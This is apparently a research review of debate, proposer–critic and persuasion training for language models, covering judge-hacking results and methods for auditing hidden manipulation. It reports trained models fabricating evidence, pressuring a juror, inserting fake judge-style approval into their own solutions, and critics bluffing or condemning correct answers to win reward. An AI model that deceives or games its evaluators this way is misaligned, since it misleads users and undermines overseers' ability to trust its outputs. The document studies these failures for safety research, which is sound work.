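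The one-turn experiment supports the same conclusion. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody can reply, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether their debaters wrote poor rebuttals or the judge failed to use good ones. An eight-billion-parameter model may be bad at refutation, and the judge, which cannot see the story, often has no way to tell which side has misread a quotation. Refutation, which the 2018 proposal relies on, made little measurable difference in these debates, but this does not show that it is useless in general.

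The one-turn experiment also isolates the effect of training against an opponent. With a single turn, the judge in both debate and double consultancy reads two speeches, each written without access to the other, so any difference in accuracy must come from how the speakers were trained. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From the halfway point on, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with every consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the final checkpoint.

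Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opposing speech in the same transcript exposes superficial tactics, because a bare assertion looks weaker next to a quotation. Self-play has a related effect. Suppose a speaker learns a confident style that makes any answer look more plausible. In consultancy, the style keeps earning reward because it raises the acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. In self-play, both copies soon learn it, so it stops deciding who wins. The reward then depends on differences between the two cases, and the true case has better material on average. This only works for tactics that help both sides equally, so a tactic that helps a false answer more than a true one would still earn reward.

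Anthropic's debaters also wrote one speech each without seeing the other's, so the absence of rebuttal cannot by itself explain why judge accuracy stayed flat there. A difference in quoting may be a better explanation. The amount of quoted text in Anthropic's debates stayed roughly constant during training, while the debaters trained by Arnesen and colleagues came to quote nearly twice as many words as at the start. When verified quotations are the judge's only reliable information, a debater that learns to quote more is likely to help the judge. The two projects also used different models, training algorithms and judges, and nobody has run the combinations that would show which difference mattered.

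### Persuasion with no one to answer

There is much more data on models persuading people with no opponent present. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had chatbots try to change the political views of tens of thousands of UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between their final ratings and those of a control group. A model with web search checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

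Three comparisons bear on optimisation for persuasion:

| Change to the chatbot | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the most persuasive reply at each turn | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

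The first row uses best-of-N selection to persuade people. A version of GPT-4o learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's view, and it chose among at least 12 candidate replies. The third row compares two releases of the same model, and OpenAI has not disclosed what changed between them, so it is not a test of training for persuasion. Prompting could add as much persuasion as the reward model, but it reduced accuracy more. Telling chatbots to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, 2.29 points ahead of a basic prompt. But when the newer GPT-4o received this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

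The number of factual claims predicted persuasion, and the falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate by 2.51 points and it was no more persuasive. But conditions that produced more claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. Participants in those conditions received about three times as many accurate claims as average and about seven times as many inaccurate ones. Debate experiments limit this problem by capping the length of speeches.

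Hackenburg and colleagues changed the weights only in the fine-tuning condition, which did not increase persuasion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models only for persuasion, using records of criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model (Qwen3 with four or eight billion parameters) acts as prosecutor, with no defence to oppose it, and must argue from a fixed list of evidence. A larger model acts as juror and gives its probability of conviction after each of three turns. The reward is the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

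After 100 training steps, a sceptical juror who began 10% convinced of guilt ended about 96% convinced on average with either of the two prosecutors. Before training, the four-billion-parameter prosecutor had moved the juror by 49 percentage points and the eight-billion one by 37. In the same trials, the prosecutors went from inventing about one piece of evidence per game to more than six. The number of distinct misaligned strategies, such as misrepresenting evidence and pressuring the juror to change its mind, grew by more than a quarter. The same prosecutors also invented more when Wei and colleagues had them sell a house or give nutrition advice. Nearly all conversations with the sceptical juror contained false information by the end, compared with 73% with a neutral one.

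Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so honest persuasion was rewarded too. The reward did not distinguish it from fabrication, and training reinforced whichever was easier to find. The prosecutors also became worse at recognising their own fabrications. When Wei and colleagues showed the same fabricated claims to successive checkpoints, later ones more often accepted them as part of the evidence.

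Three remedies gave different results. Explaining the forbidden strategies in the prompt, or first training on clean examples, reduced misconduct at the start, but the effect mostly wore off under reinforcement learning. Some of the models' reasoning identified a strategy as forbidden, yet the models used it anyway. Teaching a model to detect fabrications made it almost perfect at detection but barely changed what it wrote. Subtracting a penalty for each misaligned strategy worked best, cutting such strategies by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. However, the prosecutors' effect on the juror grew by only about a quarter, compared with 75% and 130% under unrestricted training. Adding clean examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, improved both the reduction in misaligned strategies and the gain in persuasiveness.

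The penalty requires an auditor that can compare every claim with the evidence. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) similarly rewarded models according to how closely a listener's beliefs matched the known facts, and cut deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. These methods work because the experimenter already knows the facts. Debate is meant for cases where nobody does, so it relies on the opponent to check claims against the evidence.

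### Rewarding persuasion against rewarding truth

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* that debaters optimised to win generalise better to new questions than debaters optimised to help the judge find the truth.

Their experiment changes the prompts and keeps the weights fixed. It starts with 35 short instructions in seven families, such as rational argument, flattery and deception. Over 20 generations, the prompts compete in debates about hidden QUALITY stories, the lower-rated half of each family is removed, and a model writes new variants of the rest. In the persuasion condition, a prompt's rating depends on winning. In the truth condition, the program rates pairs of prompts by how often the judge reaches the correct answer after they debate. The debaters, the judge and the model that writes new prompts all use the same Qwen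 2.5 model, with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters.

Reedi and colleagues compare the generalisation gap, which is judge accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus accuracy on new ones. Persuasion had the smaller gap in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and question count. The headline difference of 13.94 points comes from the smallest model with three training questions and three test questions, so each question is a third of the score. With 100 questions, the persuasion gaps were between −0.3 and −0.4 points at all three model sizes, and the truth gaps were 0.2, −1.9 and 2.8 points.

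A small gap between training and test accuracy is also expected from a method that never sees the answer key. Prompts selected for winning cannot fit the correct answers to the training questions, so their accuracy, good or bad, should be about the same on new questions. A small gap shows that the prompts did not overfit, but test accuracy would show whether they produce better reasoning. Reedi and colleagues say that persuasion often matched or beat truth on new questions. They also say that its advantage held as the question sets grew, but that advantage is a smaller gap, not higher accuracy. At 32 billion parameters with 100 questions, they report a slight advantage for truth.

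They also found a correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's rating and its test accuracy, with the smallest model and ten questions. That set includes a family of prompts evolved to lose, and a group of obvious failures tends to strengthen any correlation. In another run with the same model, the rational prompts led for most of the evolution, but the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only objective. Their experiment is better evidence that an objective based on winning can avoid memorising a tiny answer key than that it teaches debaters to tell the truth.

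### What an opponent adds

The most reliable of these results suggest that an opponent helps in two ways. At judgment time, the opponent supplies the case for the other answer, which accounted for most of debate's advantage over single consultancy in the Arnesen experiment. During training, the opponent reduces the reward for tactics that work equally well for any answer. The evidence for this second effect is one clean comparison on one dataset.

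Competition alone does not make persuasiveness track truth. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to compete for audiences in simulated markets, elections and social media. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, despite instructions to stay truthful. Unlike the reading-comprehension debates, these settings had no question with one correct answer and no program that verified quotations. Verified quotations do not fully explain the difference, because the consultants also had them and the judge became no more accurate as the consultants improved.

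It is tempting to read the opponent-free studies as the control group for debate, and the designs don't allow it.

| Study | What optimisation changed | Opponent during optimisation | Measure of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights | Yes, unseen | Judge accuracy |
| Arnesen and colleagues, debaters | Weights | Yes | Judge accuracy |
| Arnesen and colleagues, consultants | Weights | No | Judge accuracy |
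| Hackenburg and colleagues, reward model | Choice among replies | No | Share of accurate claims |
| Wei and colleagues | Weights | No | Fabrications and misaligned strategies |
| Reedi and colleagues | Prompts | Yes | Judge accuracy |

One group of studies measures how often judges reach correct verdicts, and the other measures how often the trained models make false claims. Both can rise together, because a judge may reach more correct verdicts from debaters that make more false claims if their better evidence helps more than the false claims mislead. Arnesen and colleagues did not count false claims, so their debaters may have made more of them while the verdicts improved. The political chatbots argued about policies that have no correct answer, and the prosecutors always argued for conviction, so neither experiment has a judge accuracy to report.

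A direct test would add a defence advocate to the trial environment, train it against the prosecutor, and count both fabrications and correct verdicts. The outcome is hard to predict from the existing results. The defence would have a reason to expose fabricated evidence, which debate relies on advocates to do. But if both advocates are copies of one model, and persuasion training makes that model worse at recognising fabrications, the defence may miss the claims it should challenge.

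Assigning sides also hides how training affects the model's own answers. When Arnesen and colleagues let the supervised debater choose a side, it chose correctly on 66% of questions. The judge, who had not read the story, got more right after a debate. They do not report the same test for the trained debater, so its better debating does not show that it would answer more truthfully when asked.

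## Testing by reinforcement learning with a proposer and a critic

In 2026, two teams trained language models in the proposer–critic format, which lets an experimenter measure whether the model's own answers improve. Both used competition-style mathematics and kept the judge fixed.

### One model in two roles

In 2026 runs at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. As proposer, the model reads a question, reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer. The same model, prompted as critic, then reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique. The judge reads both texts and votes eight times on the final answer, so six votes for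 the proposer give it a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

About half of each training batch trains the model as a proposer and the other half trains it as a critic, updating the same weights. To work out how a turn affected the reward, the program picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed and samples several versions of that turn. It continues the debate from each version to a verdict, then updates the weights using only the varied turn.

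Because only the proposer's first answer matters after training, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case as hard as possible whatever the facts. On this view, a critic that lies still serves its purpose as long as the proposer's answers are correct.

### What to log at each step

The experimenter should log the proposer's average reward, the proposer's accuracy on questions kept out of training, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and the shares of correct answers the judge rejects and wrong answers it accepts. When MCC falls, the two error rates show which player is fooling the judge.

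| Pattern during training | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Reward rises, accuracy stalls or falls, and the judge accepts more wrong answers | The proposer is hacking the judge |
| Reward falls and the judge rejects more correct answers | The critic is hacking the judge |
| Reward approaches 0 or 1 | One player wins whatever the answer, so there is little left to learn from |
| Reward and MCC hold steady while accuracy rises | The players are keeping each other in check |

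A reward that holds up on new questions doesn't show that training is working as intended. Kenton and colleagues found a much smaller gap between training and validation reward when the reward came from the judge than when it came from the answer key. With a fifth of the training data, the model trained on the key overfitted badly, while the judge-trained model still raised its reward on new questions. They think judge hacking generalises better than the mathematical skill the developer wants, because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, while mathematical skill is tied more closely to particular ones.

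Accuracy measured on training samples can be misleading. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics against frozen judges, with no critic. Accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of 12 pairings of model and judge, but no pairing gained more than four percentage points on held-out problems when the model always chose its most probable next token. Wang checked four of the pairings and found that training had mostly concentrated the model's random samples on answers it already favoured. In one of them, accuracy rose 23 points with random sampling and about 3.5 points, within the noise, without it. A comparison between protocols after the same amount of training is therefore safer evidence than a rise in accuracy since training began.

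The length of a judge's written assessments is easy to log and needs no answer key. In the DeepMind run without a critic, the assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, as both the proposer and the critic, and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The researchers compared a debate format with only a solution and a critique to one that added a rebuttal from the proposer and a closing speech from the critic. They also trained a proposer with no critic (consultancy) and a proposer rewarded according to the answer key. They expected consultancy to give the worst results and training with the answer key to give the best.

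Proposer accuracy rose in every run, and both debate runs finished between the floor and the ceiling. When the researchers replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' own model, they could no longer distinguish between the protocols. That judge classified solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic could add little.

In the four-turn debates, the weak judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The stronger judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and to a lesser degree. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms, whether or not it had found an error. In the four-turn debates, the critic sometimes approved of the solution at first and attacked it only in the closing speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

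A model can learn mathematics from a judge that turns down correct answers, as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues sampled eight debates on each question and compared each proposer's reward with the average for that question. A critic that makes the judge harsher towards every solution also lowers that average, so the harshness largely cancels out. The difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers remains, so correct answers still earn more on average.

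The following figures are invented, but they show the same pattern.

| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Correct answers accepted | 54 of 60 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 40 (40%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Judge accuracy | 78% | 51% |
| Judge MCC | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Extra reward for being correct | 0.50 | 0.35 |

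By the later stage, the proposer is still improving, and a correct answer is still 35 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one. But the judge's accuracy is about chance and the proposer's reward has halved, so the run would look like a failure on those two measures alone.

The cancellation fails if the critic gets every solution rejected, because both acceptance rates are then zero, with no difference for the proposer to learn from. Long before that, a smaller difference makes the signal noisier and learning slower. The verdicts would also be nearly useless to a developer who planned to use them for something else, such as flagging bad answers after deployment.

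Wells and colleagues ran only one random seed, and they spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for consultancy. They also did not train a proposer against a fixed critic, so they can't say how much the critic's training contributed. The advantage over consultancy is therefore fairly weak evidence. The critic's behaviour is stronger evidence because it appeared with both judges.

### With and without a critic on harder problems

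The model in Kenton and colleagues' study had more room to improve, because it initially got about a third of its answers wrong. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true labels.

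They rightly give more weight to the plateau than to the two extra points, because a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training.

The reported 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher overstates how certain the two-point difference is. The calculation treats several attempts at one question as independent, which the paper admits makes the figure overconfident. The procedure also finds each run's best stretch on the validation data and reports accuracy from that same stretch, which slightly inflates every group's result. The paper compares three pooled runs without a critic, which differ only in their random seed, with four pooled runs that have one. Three of those four had different word limits, and the other had a different critic prompt. Their curves looked alike, so pooling them is reasonable.

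The runs also differed in training speed. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning may explain some of the delay in judge hacking, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because it would not by itself produce a higher peak. Cross-play between neighbouring checkpoints also suggested that both players had stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy still did not collapse afterwards. A run without a critic at the same reduced learning rate would show how much of the delay comes from slower learning. It would also help to plot the curves against how far the model has moved from its starting point, as Wang does alongside training steps.

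The transcripts explain part of the difference. Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that approved of its own solution and were written as if by the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The proposer also wrote in a more authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes claimed that the problem itself was faulty. The judge had been instructed to ignore persuasive language.

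In one printed example, a boss adds nine letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types them from the top. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, given that letter 8 is finished by lunch. The proposer assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch, and counted 128 orders. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive when the secretary is partway through the pile, so the correct count is 704. The judge repeated the proposer's reasoning step by step and accepted it.

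With a critic in the game, the proposer dropped most of these habits, though it still took shortcuts. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, when it relied on two kinds of objection. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and it complained about ambiguities in the wording of the problem, which won a vote or two but seldom a majority.

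Critics trained with two different prompts ended up behaving the same way, because they were rewarded only when the proposer lost. One prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and the other told it to present the strongest case against every solution.

Kenton and colleagues also tried to make the judge harder to fool without adding a critic. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions led to faster judge hacking than the ordinary run. Requiring the proposer to write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and the model then deteriorated faster. In preliminary experiments, a critic that did not train alongside the proposer worked no better than no critic. This conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that, under best-of-N selection, a fixed critic works about as well as an optimised one. The difference may arise because training gives a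 proposer far more opportunity to learn a fixed critic's blind spots than selection among 50 solutions does.

### A weaker judge and an extra turn

To test a judge that couldn't solve the problems itself, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than fifty words. They compared three formats: the solution alone, the solution with a critique, and the solution with a critique and a rebuttal by the proposer. The judge's MCC was most stable with the rebuttal and least stable with the solution alone. Proposer accuracy was also highest with the rebuttal and lowest with the solution alone. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was with only a critique. In preliminary runs, adding the rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

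The weakened judge with a rebuttal started with a lower MCC than the normal judge with a critique, but its MCC declined at about the same rate. The researchers infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. This fits the arithmetic above, since a mediocre judge still rewards correct answers more often than wrong ones, but eventually stops doing so if it keeps getting worse.

In the transcripts, the critic facing the weakened judge mostly bluffed, either attributing statements to the proposer that were not in the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the question. The judge was easily swayed. A rebuttal let the proposer answer these bluffs, though its rebuttals also became more emphatic and accusatory. The extra turn improved the verdicts and the first-turn solutions but did not produce the careful exchange that was intended.

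Elasky and colleagues, who did no training, found that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge. The two results are compatible because an untrained critic seldom bluffs, which leaves the proposer little to refute. In the three model pairings where debate helped in that study, the critic reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and left its rejection of correct answers roughly unchanged. Wells and colleagues saw the judge reject correct answers far more often after training. Tests before training can therefore show that a critic's objections are useful and still fail to predict how it will behave after training.

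### Starting from a misaligned prompt

Kenton and colleagues also prompted the proposer to deceive by hiding an error that led to a wrong final answer. Accuracy started much lower, but under each protocol training raised it to a peak similar to the one reached with the normal prompt. The proposer learned to ignore the instruction, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a planted mistake. This happened with and without a critic, so it is not an effect of debate itself. The critic did help afterwards, since the proposer trained without one went on to hack the judge as before.

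Misalignment caused by a prompt is mild. The model could already solve many of these problems, and it only had to learn from the reward to ignore one paragraph of text. Kenton and colleagues leave it to future work to test models whose bad behaviour comes from earlier training.

Another version also gave the critic a deceptive prompt, telling it to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict every time. Training did not stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing them. The judge performed worse than in the ordinary debate, but proposer accuracy peaked at roughly the same level. Wells and colleagues found the same divergence in a different model family.

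### Teaching a critic to convince the judge of the truth

The critic's reward levelled off early in the main runs. To test whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly labelling solutions as right or wrong. It learned to do so reasonably well on new questions, which shows that the model could tell good solutions from bad. In the other version, the critic earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions and attack wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

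The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may too rarely change its initial verdict. The rewards in the two versions are not directly comparable, so the size of the difference means little. Its direction is still a concern, because debate relies on a stronger model being able to pass its knowledge to a weaker one. Elasky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. In their experiments, a critic helped only when it classified solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic classified solutions no better than the judge, and the judge treated the critic's disagreement as evidence without checking its claims.

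Convincing the judge of something false may be easier than convincing it of something true. If so, a critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects a proposal, correct or not, will learn to mislead the judge first.

### The word limit on the critic

All of the favourable DeepMind results depend on the cap on the critic's length. In preliminary runs without a cap, the critic soon won almost every debate and proposer accuracy collapsed. Critiques and rebuttals are limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, but the proposer's solution and the private reasoning have no limit.

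Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless something restricts the players. In their blog post, they go further and suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless the training process prevents this. This view deserves weight because it comes from the team with the best result in favour of debate, and because Wells and colleagues independently saw critics hack the judge. But it is a judgement about current models and protocols. The unrestricted runs were preliminary and used one judge, and a stronger judge might tolerate longer critiques.

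The critic also has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the proposer must write something that will survive any objection. Kenton and colleagues see some benefit in this, because it forces the proposer to be overwhelmingly convincing. A word limit reduces the critic's advantage. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic wrote more aggressively, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

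A drawback of the word limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. In one transcript, the proposer had to minimise an expression and assumed that a quantity could reach its lowest conceivable value. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out the decisive flaw, which was that at this value an equation that needs three real solutions has only one. The short critique left most of the checking to the judge, which wrote several pages of algebra, much of it leading nowhere, before it ruled correctly. The weakened judge could not have done that work. On a task such as reviewing a long record of a coding agent's actions, a few sentences might not even identify the problem.

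It is also unclear how a developer would choose the limit without an answer key. From the rewards alone, a developer could easily notice a critic that wins almost every time, but couldn't distinguish a critic that wins slightly too often from one facing a slightly worse proposer.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Carro and colleagues review both experiments and call debate a promising way to train models, with exploitation of the judge still an open challenge. Their summary is fair, but much of the apparent conflict between the experiments comes from how the teams set up their runs.

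| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Room to improve | Small | About a third of answers wrong at the start |
| Limit on each critique | 768 tokens, or several hundred words | 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer when there is a rebuttal |
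| Runs | One seed | Three without a critic, four with one |

Accuracy fell in the DeepMind run without a critic and rose in the corresponding run by Wells and colleagues. The most likely reason is task saturation. According to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions, which probably led the other team to weaken it by restricting the length of its reasoning. A proposer can only hack the judge on questions it gets wrong, so one that is right 95% of the time can gain from hacking on at most five answers in 100. At the opposite extreme, a model in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) that was trained on its own judgments, with no critic, was right only 20% of the time. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy did not change, so by the end at least 74 answers in 100 were wrong but accepted.

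Saturation affects the critic in the opposite way. With a perfect judge, a critic facing a proposer that is right 95% of the time wins only 5% of debates, so nearly all of its possible gains come from getting correct answers rejected. At 67% accuracy, the critic can win a third of debates by finding real mistakes. The critic in the MATH experiment therefore had a much stronger incentive to learn spurious criticism.

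With a critic, the judge got worse in one study and held up in the other, and word limits explain much of the difference. When Kenton and colleagues gave the critic no word limit, it overwhelmed their judge too. The judges also differed in strength. Wells and colleagues' weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, can be fooled even by a small model. In Wang's experiments, it went from accepting 28% of wrong answers to accepting 76% when judging a model with only half a billion parameters.

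Wang's results also bear on Kenton and colleagues' remark that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Among three Qwen2.5 judges, the larger ones were harder to fool. The smallest ended up accepting about 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected at the start, and the largest about 40%. A judge's ability to separate right from wrong answers before training predicted how badly it would be fooled. The gap in ability between judge and proposer predicted this less well, and in two planned comparisons the judge with the larger advantage was fooled sooner. With 12 pairings, Wang can't formally separate the effect of the judge's initial ability from that of the gap, and only one judge was smaller than the model it judged. Still, experimenters should report the judge's initial accuracy as well as the relative sizes of the two models.

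In the MATH run, the proposer kept improving while its critic hacked the judge, whereas in the unrestricted DeepMind runs accuracy collapsed. The set-ups explain this difference less well. The DeepMind critic won on almost every prompt, which would have left the proposer with almost no difference in reward to learn from. A poor reward signal also does less harm to a model that can already solve most of the questions. Wells and colleagues planned about 100 steps per run, and a longer run might have collapsed too. Nobody has tested any of these possibilities.

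Random seeds explain less than the other differences. Wells and colleagues used a single seed, so their ranking of protocols is uncertain, and the two-point gain at DeepMind is small enough to need replication. But critics hacked the judge in both laboratories and with several judges, which is hard to attribute to chance. Repeating the MATH experiment with a 100-word limit on the critic and several seeds would take little compute. Letting an unrestricted critic run to the end on the harder problems, and logging the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers separately, would be more informative.

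## How to check for manipulation that a good score hides

A rise in judge accuracy after training can hide cases where debates misled the judge. Suppose a judge answers 100 questions unaided, then answers each one again after reading a debate on it. If accuracy rises, the debates changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but the rise alone does not show how many right answers became wrong.

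| | Right after the debate | Wrong after the debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the debate | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Wrong before the debate | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, as it would if the debaters had corrected 10 verdicts and corrupted none, but the judge gave up a right answer in 8 debates. If these were training debates, the winner of each of those 8 was rewarded for whatever it did to win. If the developer uses the verdicts as labels, a fifth of the wrong labels are on questions the judge would have answered correctly without the debate.

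Residual manipulation is judge hacking that persists while average accuracy holds or rises. A corrupted verdict can be a sign of it but doesn't prove it, because the debater on the correct side may have argued badly. The checks below start with quick counts and then turn to slower work that can identify causes.

### Reversals in both directions

The auditor first compares each verdict with the view the judge held before the debate. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, people chose between a true and a false statement about a technology such as quantum computing, read a debate, and chose again. The study analysed 507 human judgements across five experiments, but the headline rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only 92 of them. Those percentages convert to the following numbers of people.

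| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 34 | 23 |
| Right before, wrong after | 4 | 18 |
| Wrong before, right after | 19 | 16 |
| Wrong before and after | 35 | 23 |
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Debate and consultancy corrected similar numbers of people, but the lone consultant talked 18 of 41 people (44%) out of a right answer, compared with 4 of 38 (11%) for debate. Consultancy changed the minds of 34 of 80 people with almost no net effect on accuracy, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

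The counts also help rule out a gain caused only by low starting accuracy. The debate group began below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if everyone had ignored the debate and guessed again at random. But guessing would have changed right and wrong answers at the same rate, whereas 35% of the people who began wrong changed their minds, compared with 11% of those who began right.

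Two more groups read debates in the same way before discussing them with other people or with models. The debates corrected 21 people and corrupted 7 in one group, and corrected 18 and corrupted 14 in the other. Across all three groups, they corrected 58 of 324 people and corrupted 25, or about 18 and 8 per hundred. These proportions are almost exactly those in the invented table.

The results for model judges were mixed, and some of the averages were misleading. Carro and colleagues gave each model judge a true or a false general belief in its prompt. With GPT-5.2 as judge, accuracy barely changed, from 51.5% to 52.5%, but the debates had corrected 32 wrong verdicts and made 28 correct ones wrong. All 28 of the new errors came from judges with the false belief, and most of the corrections came from judges with the true one, so debate had pushed each group towards the belief it had been given.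 Some of this may be instruction-following rather than persuasion, because the prompt told judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons.

Reversals are also the right basis for a significance test. McNemar's test ignores the verdicts that stayed the same and calculates how often a fair coin would split the reversals at least as unevenly. That probability is about 8% for 18 corrections and 8 corruptions, and 0.2% for 10 corrections and no corruptions. The net gain is 10 in both cases, but the evidence for a real gain is much stronger in the second.

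Some reversals are noise, because many judges change their verdicts for trivial reasons. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) added biasing cues to 4,504 comparisons and counted the changed verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so 15% of its verdicts changed but its accuracy fell by only two percentage points. An auditor therefore needs a noise baseline, and the simplest is to have the same debaters argue every question again and count the verdicts that change in each direction.

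Counting reversals is only useful if the judge had a meaningful view before the debate. When the story is hidden from the judge, its initial answer is close to a guess, so a change means little. It is better to compare the judge's verdicts on the same question after a debate between untrained debaters and after one between trained debaters. In the proposer–critic format, the judge's verdict on the solution alone can serve as the prior view. Neither comparison will catch a debater that keeps a mistaken judge from correcting its mistake, because the verdict doesn't change.

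### A second judge

A trick that works only on the training judge should fail on another judge, so the auditor shows the same transcripts to a judge not used in training. Arnesen and colleagues did this and found that win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. They infer that the consultants learned what convinced one particular judge, while the debaters may have learned arguments that work more generally.

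Part of the difference between the two correlations is probably due to the range of win rates, which spanned 36 points over training for the debaters and only about 14 for the consultants. A narrower range lowers a correlation when the noise stays the same. At the debaters' noise level, the consultants' range would lower a correlation of 0.98 to roughly 0.88. A large gap remains, although the consultants' win rates were probably also noisier, because each debater met many opponents.

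A correlation between win rates cannot show that either judge is right, because both may fall for the same trick. Individual verdicts are more informative. If the training judge is wrong about a debate and the second judge is right, the winner may have exploited a weakness peculiar to the training judge. Any two judges will disagree about some debates, so the number of such cases should be compared with the number at the start of training.

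A judge model from a different developer may have the same flaws. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had five models compare responses with identical content, one formatted with markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points) and one in plain prose. Two Gemini models, a Claude model and a Llama model strongly preferred the formatted version, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral. On a sample of 30 pairs, the first four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators. If a debater had learned to win over a Gemini judge with formatting, a Claude judge would probably have confirmed its wins, and only GPT-4o or a person would have exposed the problem. So it is worth paying people to judge at least a sample of the transcripts.

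### Evidence and repetition

Some changes in the debaters' writing, such as the number of words they quote, are easy to count at every checkpoint. In the Arnesen experiment, the debaters' quoted words nearly doubled. The consultants' fell by 70% over their training, although this drop was barely significant because the numbers varied so much. Of the material the final consultant quoted in its second speech, 98% had already appeared in its first, even though the second speech was supposed to add new arguments.

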